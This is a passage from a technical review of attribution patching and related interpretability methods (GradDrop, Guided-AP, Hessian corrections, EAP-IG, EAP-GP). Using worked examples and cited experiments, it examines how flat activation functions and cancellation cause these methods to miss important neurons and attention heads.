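The paper compares methods by the "cost of verified recall", which is the number of forward passes needed to find and confirm the $K$ nodes with the largest true effects by working down the ranking from the top, including the compute used for scoring. After scoring, a perfect ranking would need only $K$ passes. If nine of the ten most important nodes are at the top and the tenth is at rank 5,000, confirming nine takes about nine passes but confirming all ten takes 5,000.

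Attribution patching did much better on this measure than patching nodes in random order, in blocks or in random subsets. On the single pairs with a clear task, relaxing the target from finding all of the top nodes to finding 90% of them showed that the remaining false negatives were a small minority. Attribution patching was only somewhat less effective on the unrelated passages, so its success does not seem to depend on carefully matched prompts.

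These results are encouraging for neurons, but only at the post-activation, where Kramár and colleagues scored them. A neuron's own flat region can't affect its score at that site, so the experiments don't measure how often attribution patching misses a pre-activation. The attention results include any misses caused by later MLP units that are off, but don't separate them from other misses.

The saturation Kramár and colleagues demonstrated was in attention. On the city pair in Pythia-12B, many important nodes that ranked low were queries and keys that substantially changed the attention probabilities when patched. Recomputing the softmax for these nodes, instead of approximating it with a gradient, removed most of the false negatives.

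### Misses from cancellation

Kramár and colleagues attribute the largest neuron misses they corrected to cancellation between a neuron's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers. As evidence, they divide the size of each neuron's direct effect by the size of its total effect. For the three largest misses they highlight, the ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 among nodes with any direct effect. Suppose the first neuron has a direct effect of 5.35 and an indirect effect of -4.35, for a total of 1. If attribution patching overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 23%, the two estimates cancel and the score is zero. For the second neuron, a 9% overestimate would also give a score of zero.

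The third neuron had no direct effect to cancel an indirect one, but two indirect effects through different layers may have cancelled each other.

GradDrop, the correction that Kramár and colleagues propose, tries to break up the cancellation. It blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, recomputes all the scores, and averages their absolute values over the layers:

$$\hat{c}_{\text{GradDrop}}(n) = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big|\hat{I}_{\ell}(n)\big|$$

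Here $L$ is the number of layers and $\hat{I}_\ell(n)$ is the score of node $n$ with the gradient through layer $\ell$ blocked. The divisor is $L-1$ because blocking a node's own layer always removes its direct effect.

In the example, suppose the whole indirect effect passes through one later layer and the estimates are 5.35 and -5.35. Blocking that layer leaves a score of 5.35. Blocking the neuron's own layer removes both effects, and blocking any other layer leaves them cancelling. In a 36-layer model, the average is $5.35/35 = 0.15$. This is well below the true effect of 1 but may be enough to move the neuron off the bottom of the ranking. The method needs one backward pass per layer, or about half as many if the software reuses intermediate results.

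GradDrop can't restore a slope that is zero. An attribution score is a sum over the paths from a component to the output, and each path's term is a product that includes the slope of every unit on the path. GradDrop blocks a layer, which only removes terms from this sum. That helps when large terms have cancelled, but if a suppressor acts only through a ReLU unit that is off, all its terms are zero and removing some of them changes nothing. With GELU, the suppressor in the earlier example contributes -0.43 when the path is open and zero when it is blocked, and neither value is close to its true effect of 3.04.

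This also limits what we can learn about saturation from the three neurons. Kramár and colleagues selected them because GradDrop had improved their ranks, and GradDrop would not improve the rank of a neuron hidden by a zero slope further downstream. The examples show that cancellation causes large misses, but not that saturation is rarer.

### Why the edge correlation does not settle it

The $R^2$ of 0.27 that Syed and colleagues found between attribution scores and true patch effects does not show that misses are common. The small model they used has four attention layers and no MLP blocks, so none of the error can come from an MLP unit in a flat region. $R^2$ also does not distinguish misses from overestimates, and the outliers they examined were overestimates.

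They also tested GPT-2 Small, which does have MLP blocks, but found that activation patching on every edge would take too much compute. Instead, they checked whether the highest-scoring edges matched circuits that other researchers had identified. Attribution patching did well on this test, but those researchers could have left out the same edges that it misses.

No published study appears to have measured what share of attribution patching's misses comes from flat MLP units. *EAP-GP* (2025) traces errors in edge scores to near-zero gradients, but these are gradients of the whole model's output, and they can vanish at an MLP unit or in attention. Zhang and Wang separate error at the patched component from error in the network after it, but a flat MLP unit can be in either place.

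In an ungated model, researchers could easily count the important neurons that are missed because of their own activation functions. They would score every neuron at both the pre-activation and the post-activation, compare both scores with the same set of measured effects, and count the important neurons that rank low only at the pre-activation. Measuring how often upstream components are missed would take more work, because each one can act through thousands of units.

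### Comparing the two prompts

An analyst can look for possible misses with information that attribution patching has already collected. The two forward passes give each unit's pre-activation on both prompts, and the backward pass gives the gradient at its output. For an ungated unit, we can estimate how much credit the flat slope removes:

$$\text{gap} = \Big|\big[\phi(z_{\text{noise}}) - \phi(z_{\text{clean}})\big] - \phi'(z_{\text{clean}})\,(z_{\text{noise}} - z_{\text{clean}})\Big| \cdot \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a}\right|$$

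The first part is the gap between the unit's actual change in output and the linear estimate of that change. For the worked unit, which goes from -2 to +3, the gap is 3 with ReLU and 3.47 with GELU. If the unit goes from -2 to -1 instead, the ReLU gap is 0. For SwiGLU, the gap is between the change in the gated product and the linear estimate from both branches.

Ranking units by this gap is better than listing every unit whose pre-activation changes sign, because it also picks up units in the dip of GELU or SiLU and gives little weight to sign changes that hardly affect the output metric. The ranking still relies on the gradient downstream of the unit, so it will miss a unit that acts only through another unit that is off.

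An analyst cannot tell from a large gap which upstream component matters. For example, the earlier unit that two suppressors hold at -7 has a large gap if neither suppressor is active on the noise prompt, but patching either suppressor alone has no effect.

The comparison can also miss an important suppressor. Suppose a ReLU unit's pre-activation is $z = e - s$, where $e$ excites the unit and $s$ suppresses it.

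| Run | $e$ | $s$ | $z$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 3 | 5 | -2 | 0 |
| Noise prompt | 0 | 1 | -1 | 0 |
| Clean prompt with $s$ patched | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The unit is off on both prompts, so its gap is zero. But patching $s$ leaves the excitation from the clean prompt in place, and the unit turns on. The attribution score for $s$ is zero, although its patch effect is 2. To catch this case, we must calculate the unit's pre-activation after patching $s$ alone, as Kramár and colleagues propose for edges. Checking every pair of component and unit takes far more computation than comparing two stored values per unit.

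### A statistical limit on what was missed

Kramár and colleagues also developed a test that doesn't use gradients. It puts an upper limit on the effect of any node outside the top of the ranking, which they took to be the first 1,024 nodes. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a random prompt pair and a random subset of nodes, including each node with a small probability $q$. They tried 1% and 3%, because larger values had done worse in early tests.
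2. Patch the whole subset at once and record the change in the output metric. Repeat this many times.
3. For each node, calculate the average change when the subset included it and the average when it did not. The difference $d$ between these averages estimates the node's effect.
4. Use the spread of the results to calculate the standard error $\text{SE}$ of that difference. The limit for the node is then
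$$\theta = |d| + t\cdot\text{SE}$$
where $t$ comes from a one-sided Welch's t-test, a standard test for comparing two averages, and depends on the desired confidence level.
5. Take the largest limit among all the nodes outside the top of the ranking.

For example, suppose we patch 10,000 random subsets with $q = 3\%$, so each node is in about 300 of them. If the recorded changes have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error is about 0.029. For a node with a difference of 0.02, the limit at 99% confidence is $0.02 + 2.34 \times 0.029 = 0.09$. Four times as many subsets would lower it to about 0.05.

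The overall limit will usually be looser because chance alone gives some nodes a large difference. Among a million nodes with no effect, we expect the largest difference to be nearly five standard errors from zero. With 10,000 subsets, that makes the overall limit about 0.21. Finding smaller misses in a large model therefore takes many more forward passes.

When Kramár and colleagues ran the test on a single prompt pair, it found the largest real false negative fairly early. On a set of pairs with no large false negative, the limit kept falling as they added samples. The test is especially efficient on sets like this because each sample needs only one pair, while checking 1,024 nodes individually takes 1,024 passes for every pair.

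The test remains valid when an activation function is flat, because each sample measures what the model actually does. But the test only covers the nodes included in the random subsets. If those nodes are post-activations, a low limit doesn't rule out a missed pre-activation or attention head. With a set of prompts, the limit applies to the average signed effect, so a node can still be missed if it matters on only a few prompts or has opposite effects on different prompts.

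The test also assumes that the effects of the patched nodes roughly add up. The unit with two suppressors breaks this assumption because its output rises by 3 only when a patch removes both. When $q$ is 3%, a subset that contains one suppressor also contains the other 3% of the time, so the estimated effect of each is $0.03 \times 3 = 0.09$ instead of zero. Kramár and colleagues show that under a simple model of pairwise interactions, this bias equals $q$ times the node's total interaction with the others, so a smaller $q$ reduces it.

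### Correcting scores with exact measurements

Guided-AP, proposed by Zhang and colleagues, measures a sample of components exactly and uses the errors to correct the remaining scores. On a single prompt, it measures 256 neurons in each layer. The first 64 are a random sample spread evenly over the ranking by score, and the other 192 are the highest-scoring neurons outside that sample. The method adds the median error in the random sample to the score of every neuron it doesn't measure.

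Zhang and colleagues compared Guided-AP with a baseline that used the same running time to measure only the highest-scoring neurons. Guided-AP reduced the mean error by 17% to 26% on Gemma-2-9B and by 11% to 24% on Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. The next table shows the total error on Gemma as a percentage of the total true effect, using a smaller set of prompts on which they compared more methods.

| Method | Identifying a person | Recalling a fact | Subject–verb agreement |
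|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching alone | 1.47% | 1.83% | 1.40% |
| Also measuring the highest scores | 1.29% | 1.73% | 0.91% |
| Measuring the highest AtP\* scores | 1.29% | 1.72% | 0.90% |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 1.23% | 0.72% |

Attribution patching was already accurate here. A completely missed neuron adds its whole effect to the total error, so on a prompt with a 1.83% error, it can account for at most 1.83% of the layer's total effect. That limit is still about 260 times the average neuron's share, since each layer has 14,336 neurons. But Guided-AP and the simpler method both found nearly all of the ten largest effects on Gemma, so they rarely missed the most important neurons.

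What this implies about saturation depends on where in the gated block Zhang and colleagues patch, and they say only that the components are MLP neurons. Their counts match the width of the block's hidden layer, but the gate branch, the up branch and the gated product all have that width. The gated product seems most likely, because it is the value that each neuron passes on to the rest of the model. If so, the gate's flat region can't hide a neuron's effect at that site, and the small errors are little evidence about patches to the gate or to upstream components.

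Guided-AP is also better at reducing the average error than at finding an individual miss. For example, a neuron might have a true effect of 3 but a score of 0. If the median error is 0.01, its corrected score is 0.01. The random sample would include that neuron less than 0.5% of the time, and the remaining measurements go to neurons with high scores.

A second version of the method uses earlier prompts to correct its estimates. Zhang and colleagues tested it on attention heads, whose errors tend to recur across prompts for the same task. For recalling facts, correcting each head's average effect in this way reduced the error by 75% to 79%. The correction could in principle reveal a component that attribution patching misses every time, but they chose which heads to measure by starting with the highest scores on each prompt, and measured only 10% to 28% of the heads at least once. A head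 that always scores near zero would probably never be measured, so an analyst looking for misses should choose some of the calibration measurements at random.

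## Does the error arise at the unit or further downstream?

Zhang and Wang argue that most of attribution patching's error comes from the network after the patched component, and little from the component's own activation function. If so, a flat region inside a patched unit would be a minor problem. Their results for attention heads support this claim, but their results for MLP neurons patched at the pre-activation are evidence against it.

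### The correction and the reliability score

Zhang and Wang tested seven models from five families (GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1), ranging from 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The tasks were recalling facts, working out which person receives something, and completing sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the model should prefer a later year. They created the noise prompts by swapping names or replacing one token with a random one, and measured the true effects with activation patching.

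Their method keeps one more term of the Taylor expansion than attribution patching does. Let $M$ be the output metric as a function of the patched activation $a$, and let $\delta$ be the difference between the activation's noise and clean values. Then

$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) = \nabla M\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \text{remainder}$$

The first term on the right is the attribution patching score, and the correction adds the second term. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the entries of the activation. For a single neuron, $H$ is one number.

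For an activation with thousands of entries, $H$ would be too large to compute in full, but the correction needs only the product $H\delta$. The software takes the dot product of the gradient with $\delta$, which gives a single number, and differentiates that number in one more backward pass to get $H\delta$.

The reliability score compares the second-order term with the original estimate $\hat I$:

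$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H\,\delta|}{2\,|\hat I|}$$

Zhang and Wang suggest running attribution patching on every component, then correcting only those whose score exceeds a threshold. A score of 0.3 means the correction would change the estimate by 30%. In a test on heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half. Only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large.

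### Evidence for a downstream cause

The Hessian covers everything between the patched activation and the output. Zhang and Wang found that this network curvature was 2 to 66 times larger than the curvature of the activation function alone. The activation function's curvature barely correlated with attribution patching's error (0.04), and a correction based on it alone gave errors of over 750%. The Hessian correction reduced the median error at attention heads by 72% to 90%.

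The correction partly fixed a false negative for a GPT-2 Small head that detects repeated names. The head's true effect of 0.765 ranks seventh among the model's 144 heads, but attribution patching gave it a score of 0.174 and ranked it 27th. The correction raised the score to 0.404, still little more than half the true effect, and the rank to 12th.

The error at an attention head's output must arise downstream, because only a matrix, and no activation function, lies between that output and the residual stream. The same is true of the residual stream, a whole MLP layer's output and a neuron's post-activation. Nanda had already found that the linear estimate worked well for head outputs in GPT-2 Small but badly for the residual stream and the first MLP layer. He linked this to layer normalisation, which makes the effect of a change depend on its size relative to the rest of the stream. Zhang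 and Wang's measurements in Pythia-410M fit that account, with a median error of 4.1% for head outputs and 45.4% for the residual stream.

But an error that arises downstream can still come from a flat activation function. In the earlier example, a suppressor $s$ holds a ReLU unit off through $z = 3 - s$. If we patch the suppressor, attribution patching misses an effect of 3, and the error counts as downstream because the ReLU comes after the patched component. If we patch the unit's pre-activation instead, the same ReLU causes the same error, but it now counts as local. So even if most error is downstream, flat regions could cause much of it.

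### What the local measure leaves out

The comparison between local and network curvature also has a flaw. Let a unit have pre-activation $z$ and output $a = \phi(z)$. By the chain rule, the second derivative of the metric with respect to the pre-activation is

$$\frac{d^2M}{dz^2} = M''(a)\,\phi'(z)^2 + M'(a)\,\phi''(z)$$

The first term comes from curvature in the later network, and the second from the unit's own curvature multiplied by $M'(a)$, the gradient of the metric at the unit's output. Zhang and Wang measure local curvature as $\tfrac12\phi''(z)\,\delta^2$, which omits $M'(a)$, and their appendices do not add it. Their local quantity is therefore a change in the unit's output, while their network quantity is a change in the metric.

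Suppose a GELU unit moves from 0 to 0.5 and the later network only multiplies its output by 0.03. All the curvature is then in the unit itself.

| Estimate | Value |
|---|---|
| True change in the metric | 0.0104 |
| Attribution patching | 0.0075 |
| With the local correction, including $M'(a)$ | 0.0105 |
| With the local correction, omitting $M'(a)$ | 0.107 |

The local correction is almost exact when it includes the missing factor, but without that factor the estimate is ten times too large, an error of about 930%. If the later network multiplied the output by -0.03 instead, the correction without the factor would move the estimate in the wrong direction. Omitting the factor could therefore by itself produce both the large errors and the weak correlation that Zhang and Wang report, even if all the error were local.

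The ratio of 2 to 66 is also hard to interpret. When the later network is linear, the ratio of network to local curvature equals the size of $M'(a)$, so a gradient of 10 would give a ratio of 10 with no downstream curvature. But the gradient at one neuron among thousands may well be smaller than 1, and including it would then shrink the local contribution and strengthen Zhang and Wang's case.

### The same neuron at two sites

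Zhang and Wang's experiments include a better test. In an ungated model, patching a neuron's pre-activation has the same effect as patching its post-activation, and the later network is the same too. We can therefore split the error of the pre-activation score exactly:

$$I - \hat I(z) = M'(a)\big[\Delta a - \phi'(z)\,\Delta z\big] + \big[I - M'(a)\,\Delta a\big]$$

Here $I$ is the true patch effect, and $\Delta z$ and $\Delta a$ are the changes in the neuron's pre-activation and post-activation. The first part is the error from the neuron's own function, and its size is the gap an analyst can compute from the two prompts. The second part is the error of the post-activation score, which comes entirely from the later network.

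| Model | Median error at the pre-activation | After correction | Median error at the post-activation | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 35.2% | 11.7% | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 35.4% | 15.6% | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| GPT-2 Small | 32.8% | 12.1% | not reported | not reported |

The median error was about six to eight times larger at the pre-activation, where the estimate has to pass through the neuron's own activation function, than at the other site. If the later network had caused most of the error, the two sites should have had similar errors.

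The effect of the correction points to the same conclusion. It reduced the error by 56% to 67% at pre-activations but by only 2% to 7% at post-activations. Zhang and Wang attribute the small gains at post-activations to the response being nearly linear after the activation function. If so, most of the curvature that the correction captures at the pre-activation must come from the neuron itself.

AtP\* hardly helped at this site, lowering the median error in Pythia-410M from 35.2% to 33.8%. We would expect this if the slope of the neuron's own activation function causes the error, because GradDrop cannot restore that slope. However, Zhang and Wang had to rebuild AtP\* from its description, and their account of GradDrop differs from the layer-by-layer method that Kramár and colleagues proposed.

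These results describe typical neurons, not the worst misses. Zhang and Wang sampled 256 neurons per layer, and a median would barely change if a few had very large errors. Errors can be that concentrated, as in a later GPT-2 example where Zhang and colleagues found that four components accounted for 80% of the error. Zhang and Wang also tested individual neurons only in GELU models, so their results do not show how large the local error is for the gate of a SwiGLU unit.

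### One correction on the worked unit

The correction mostly doesn't repair the worked unit, which is switched off, despite the median reduction of 56% to 67%. The metric is the unit's output, so $M'(a) = 1$, there is no downstream curvature, and the correction contains only the unit's own second derivative. The table also includes units that start deeper in the tail, at -5.

| Unit | True change | Attribution patching | With one correction | Reliability score |
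|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, -2 to 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | Infinite by convention |
| GELU, -2 to 3 | 3.04 | -0.43 | -1.78 | 3.2 |
| SiLU, -2 to 3 | 3.10 | -0.45 | 0.17 | 1.4 |
| GELU, -5 to 3 | 3.00 | -0.00006 | -0.0012 | 19 |
| SiLU, -5 to 3 | 2.89 | -0.21 | -0.84 | 2.9 |

The correction assumes that the curvature stays the same as at the clean value. When that value is -2, the correction makes the GELU estimate worse and the SiLU estimate only slightly better.

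The correction also fails to fix the estimate for a gated unit. In the earlier SwiGLU example, the gate goes from -2 to 3 and the up branch goes from 1 to 2. For a component that feeds both branches, the correction changes the estimate from -0.69 to -0.52, while the true effect is 5.95.

### Why higher derivatives vanish too

In a flat region, the second derivative approaches zero along with the slope. Every derivative of GELU from the second onwards is a polynomial times the bell curve, which shrinks much faster than any polynomial grows. SiLU is close to $ze^z$ far into its tail, and the $n$th derivative of $ze^z$ is $(z+n)e^z$, which also approaches zero because the exponential shrinks faster than $z+n$ grows in magnitude. Using a third or fourth term would only move the problem further into the tail.

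Even strong curvature in the later network cannot make up for the unit's small slope, because the chain rule multiplies the downstream term $M''(a)$ by the square of that slope. For GELU at -5, the square is about $5 \times 10^{-11}$, so almost none of the curvature appears in the second derivative with respect to the pre-activation.

ReLU's derivatives of every order are exactly zero for negative inputs. *SmoothHess* (2023), which studies how input features interact, points out that a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs is piecewise linear, so its Hessian is zero almost everywhere. A transformer with ReLU units also has attention and normalisation, so its full Hessian need not be zero, but a path through an inactive ReLU contributes nothing to it.

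Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, get around the problem by replacing each ReLU with SoftPlus, a smooth curve of similar shape:

$$\text{SoftPlus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big)$$

A larger $\beta$ makes the curve bend more sharply and match ReLU more closely. On the worked unit, the second-order estimate is 1.91 at $\beta = 1$, compared with a true ReLU change of 3. At $\beta = 10$, it falls to about 0.0000003, because the smoothed curve is again flat at -2. A small $\beta$ recovers some of the effect but changes the function being studied. At $\beta = 1$, a unit with a pre-activation of 0 outputs 0.69 instead of 0.

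### What the error bound covers

Zhang and Wang prove a limit on the error that remains after the correction. They assume that the second derivative changes at a bounded rate along the path from the clean value to the noise value. If $L_3$ is that bound, the remaining error is at most

$$\frac{L_3\,|\delta|^3}{6}$$

A ReLU unit that crosses zero breaks this assumption because its slope jumps from 0 to 1. If the unit stays on one side of zero, its own function is linear over the whole path and needs no correction. The bound therefore excludes the ReLU units that cause false negatives.

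GELU and SiLU satisfy the assumption, but the bound is too loose to be useful for the worked unit. Zhang and Wang give $L_3$ as about 0.779 for GELU, so the error could be as large as $0.779 \times 125/6 = 16.2$. For SiLU, $L_3$ is about 0.308 and the bound is 6.4. Both bounds are larger than the effects themselves, which are about 3. The actual errors after correction are 4.8 for GELU and 2.9 for SiLU.

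### A warning without a repair

The correction fails on the worked unit, but the reliability score correctly marks the corrected estimate as unreliable. All the scores in the table are well above the threshold of 0.3. The GELU unit that starts at -5 has the highest finite score, 19, yet its correction changes the estimate by only about -0.001. The score is a ratio of two numbers that both approach zero in the tail, so it can be large even when neither number is informative about the size of the effect.

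The score also doesn't distinguish units that the patch switches on from units that it leaves off. A GELU unit that moves from -5 to -3 has a score of 4.8, but its output changes by only -0.004. With ReLU, the estimate for any switched-off unit is zero, and Zhang and Wang set the score to infinity when the estimate is zero, so every switched-off unit, including dead ones, would exceed the threshold at its pre-activation. In a sparse model such as T5-Base, the score would flag nearly every MLP unit.

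It is safer to use the score to choose components for activation patching than to apply the correction to them, but this still requires many runs in a large model. The lowest share of components that Zhang and Wang report flagging at the 0.3 threshold is 7%, which would mean about 190 million forward passes for the 2.7 billion nodes in Chinchilla. An analyst could shorten the list by ranking the flagged neurons on their gap between the two prompts, which separates the unit that moves to +3 from the one that moves only to -3.

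### Splitting the correction into steps

Zhang and Wang's multi-step version does recover the worked unit. It divides the distance between the clean and noise values into $K$ equal steps and recomputes the gradient and the Hessian-vector product at the start of each one:

$$\hat I_K = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\left[\nabla M(a_k)\cdot\frac{\delta}{K} + \frac12\,\frac{\delta^\top}{K}\,H(a_k)\,\frac{\delta}{K}\right], \qquad a_k = a + \frac{k}{K}\,\delta$$

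The first step may still start in the flat region, but later steps start on the steep part of the curve.

| Function | True change | One step | Two steps | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3 | 0 | 2.5 | 2 |
| GELU | 3.04 | -1.78 | 3.54 | 3.03 |
| SiLU | 3.10 | 0.17 | 3.16 | 3.10 |

Five steps are enough for GELU and SiLU. For the GELU unit that starts at -5, they give an estimate of 3.03 when the actual change is 3.00. For the SwiGLU unit whose two branches both change, they give 5.88 when the true effect is 5.95.

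The estimate for ReLU improves more slowly because the second derivative never contributes, so the estimate is only a sum of slopes. With five steps, the starting points are -2, -1, 0, 1 and 2. If the software sets the slope at 0 to 0, only the last two steps contribute and the estimate is 2. Two steps happen to give a better estimate because the second starts at 0.5. With 20 steps, the estimate is 2.75.

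Zhang and Wang found a similar overshoot in a trained model. On the task of identifying a person, a single correction step raised the error for the five most important attention heads in Pythia-410M from 22% to 47%, while five steps lowered it to 18%. In GPT-2 Small on the same task, one step lowered the error from 18% to 12%, and five steps lowered it to 3%.

On Pythia, the error stopped falling after about ten steps, even though ever smaller steps should converge on the exact patch effect in a smooth network. The remaining error may come from very abrupt changes along the path, numerical problems or a mismatch between the effect the method estimates and the one activation patching measures.

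The amount of computation is a more serious limitation. Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per step for each component, so five steps take ten. They show that this compares well with integrated gradients, but activation patching is the more relevant comparison for a single component. Activation patching gives the exact answer with one forward pass in which the component is fully replaced, whereas each intermediate point needs its own forward pass with the component partly replaced. Moving many components along the path together would let them share these passes, but the estimates would then include interactions between the components.

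## Do path averages and finite differences recover a switched-off unit?

Both methods recover the unit in the worked example. A path average samples the slope at several points between the clean and noise values, and a finite difference evaluates the activation function at both ends and subtracts. This is hard to do for every component in a model, because the versions that need a practical amount of compute either move many components together or make them share one slope.

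### Averaging slopes on the worked unit

For the ReLU unit that goes from -2 to +3, the clean gradient gives an estimate of 0 and the noise gradient gives 5. Their mean is 2.5, close to the true change of 3. We can average over the whole path by dividing it into ten equal parts and taking the slope at the middle of each. Four of the slopes are 0 and six are 1, so the average is 0.6 and the estimate is $5 \times 0.6 = 3$.

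The table adds the smoother functions and a component that feeds both branches of a SwiGLU unit, where the gate goes from -2 to 3 and the up branch goes from 1 to 2.

| Unit | True change | Mean of the two gradients | Five points, including the clean end | Ten midpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 3 |
| GELU | 3.04 | 2.32 | 2.5 | 3.04 |
| SiLU | 3.10 | 2.49 | 2.5 | 3.10 |
| SwiGLU, both branches | 5.95 | 6.52 | 4.54 | 5.95 |

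The mean of the two gradients is crude, but it rarely misses a unit whose output changes. If a ReLU unit's input goes from $-c$ to $n$, for positive $c$ and $n$, its output changes by $n$ and the estimate is $(c+n)/2$, which is never less than half the true change. The estimate can be far too large, though. A unit whose input goes from -20 to +1 gets a score of 10.5 for a change of 1. Such overestimates are tolerable if the analyst verifies the top-ranked units.

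Path averages can fail when the steep part of the path is short, because too few samples land on it. Suppose a ReLU unit's input goes from -8 to +0.5, so its output changes by 0.5. With five midpoints, every sample lands where the unit is off, and the estimate is 0. Ten midpoints give 0.85, and a hundred give 0.51.

### One activation at a time

Integrated gradients can be applied to an internal activation by treating it as though it were an input. With $f(a)$ as the metric when the component's activation is $a$, and $\Delta a = a_{\text{noise}} - a_{\text{clean}}$, the score is

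$$\hat I_{\text{IG}}(n) = \Delta a\int_0^1 f'(a_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\,\Delta a)\,d\alpha = f(a_{\text{noise}}) - f(a_{\text{clean}})$$

The right-hand side is the patch effect, so the score is exact when only one component changes. But activation patching gives the same number with less computation, as with the multi-step correction.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., 2024) makes the idea practical by moving a whole group of components at once. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) describes each group as a set of activations that the model computes in parallel, such as all the features in one MLP block. No component in a group feeds into another, so one backward pass gives a valid gradient for all of them. The method still has to process the groups one at a time. A 12-layer model has 37 groups (the embeddings, plus an attention block, an MLP block and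 a point in the residual stream for each layer), so ten steps take 370 forward and backward passes.

Moving a group together also includes interactions in the scores, so two suppressors in the same block that jointly keep a later unit off would both get credit.

### Moving every activation together

Hanna and colleagues remove the dependence on depth with EAP-IG, short for edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. They blend the token embeddings of the two prompts, run the whole model on each blend, and average the gradients. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the score is

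$$\hat I(u \to v) = (a_u^{\text{noise}} - a_u^{\text{clean}})^\top\,\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\left.\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial r_v}\right|_{x_k}, \qquad x_k = x^{\text{noise}} + \tfrac{k}{m}\,(x^{\text{clean}} - x^{\text{noise}})$$

where $a_u$ is the output of $u$, $r_v$ is the input of $v$ and $x$ stands for the embeddings. They use $m = 5$, so the method takes about five times as long as edge attribution patching with a single gradient, whatever the model's depth. The samples include the clean end of the path but not the noise end, as in the five-point column above. Blending also makes it possible to use the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the metric, because its gradient is zero only at the unpatched run.

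The saving changes what we measure. Activation patching changes one component and leaves the rest of the clean run alone, but EAP-IG changes everything at once. The next table shows how this affects a suppressor of a ReLU unit, assuming that the activations move in straight lines and that we take enough samples to estimate the integral accurately.

| Case | Patch effect of one suppressor | Mean of the two gradients | Path moving everything | Path moving only that suppressor |
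|---|---|---|---|---|
| One suppressor: $z = 3 - s$, $s$ from 5 to 0 | 3 | 2.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Excitation also falls: $z = e - s$, $e$ from 3 to 0, $s$ from 5 to 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Two suppressors: $z = 3 - s_1 - s_2$, each from 5 to 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

The middle row is a false negative that adding steps cannot fix, because the unit stays off along the whole path when both inputs move. In the last row, EAP-IG gives each suppressor half of their joint effect of 3. As with the capped sum, these scores are false positives by the standard of activation patching, but they reveal the pair.

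EAP-IG also introduces an error. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, call EAP-IG's path integral misspecified because it averages the gradient before multiplying by the activation's total change, which is correct only if the activation changes at a constant rate along the path.

In the earlier chain of two ReLU units, the path average underestimates the first unit's effect. Let $a = \text{ReLU}(z)$, with $z$ going from -2 to 3, and let the metric be $\text{ReLU}(a - 2)$. The activation $a$ stays at 0 for the first 40% of the path and then climbs to 3, while the metric rises from 0 to 1. The gradient with respect to $a$ is 1 only over the last fifth of the path, so its average is 0.2 and the score for $a$ is $3 \times 0.2 = 0.6$, compared with a true effect of 1.

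An older method, conductance, avoids the error by multiplying each gradient by the distance that the activation has just moved:

$$\text{Cond}(a) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{m}\left.\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial a}\right|_{x_i}\big(a(x_i) - a(x_{i-1})\big)$$

In the example, the steep stretch runs from $a = 2$ to $a = 3$, so the score approaches 1 as the steps get smaller. Conductance needs almost no extra computation because the forward passes have already produced the activations, but Arora and colleagues note that recent benchmarks of gradient-based attribution do not use it.

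### What EAP-IG recovers in trained models

Hanna and colleagues tested EAP-IG on six tasks in GPT-2 Small. They used the scores to build circuits, then replaced every edge outside the circuit with its value from the noise prompt and measured faithfulness, which is how much of the model's performance survived.

The largest differences were on subject–verb agreement and on naming a word's category. For agreement, the single-gradient circuits were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 edges, partly because they lacked the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP block. EAP-IG gave that edge a high score. Path averaging therefore seems to have corrected a false negative. The edge ends at a layer of GELU units, but Hanna and colleagues did not check whether flat units caused its low single-gradient score.

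EAP-IG did not beat activation patching on every task. In naming who receives an object, circuits built from activation patching scores quickly passed a faithfulness of 0.8, while those from both gradient methods levelled off at 0.6.

The evidence for EAP-IG is weaker when its scores are compared with the measured effects of patching edges individually. Its scores correlated better with those effects than the single-gradient scores did, at above 0.8 on every task, but its total error was not consistently lower. Its ranking of all the edges matched the measured ranking less closely than the single-gradient ranking did, and it was more accurate mainly among the top 50 or so. EAP-IG therefore seems to recover some important edges without improving the overall ranking.

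Faithfulness is also a weak test for missing suppressors. A circuit can match the model's performance while omitting components that lower that performance, and Hanna and colleagues suspect that one of their best circuits did this. Their selection rule uses absolute scores to avoid the problem, but it still omits a suppressor whose score is near zero.

They also tested the mean of the clean and noise gradients, at Nanda's suggestion. Five-step EAP-IG did better than this mean only on subject–verb agreement. Two-step EAP-IG did worse, probably because it never uses the gradient from the noise prompt. The mean is a sensible default for an analyst worried about switched-off units, because it needs only one more backward pass than attribution patching and a missed unit is likely to be on under the noise prompt.

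### Do flat stretches spoil the average?

*EAP-GP* argues that EAP-IG still suffers from saturation. On the task of naming who receives an object, the gradient for one edge in GPT-2 Small was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the straight path. The paper proposes a path that bends to avoid flat regions. Each step moves in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output closer to its output on the noise prompt.

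The resulting circuits were more faithful on most tasks. These are the percentages for GPT-2 Small when the circuit keeps 2.5% of the edges.

| Task | One gradient | EAP-IG | EAP-GP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming who receives an object | 57 | 62 | 80 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 76 | 85 | 96 |
| Gender bias | 90 | 91 | 91 |
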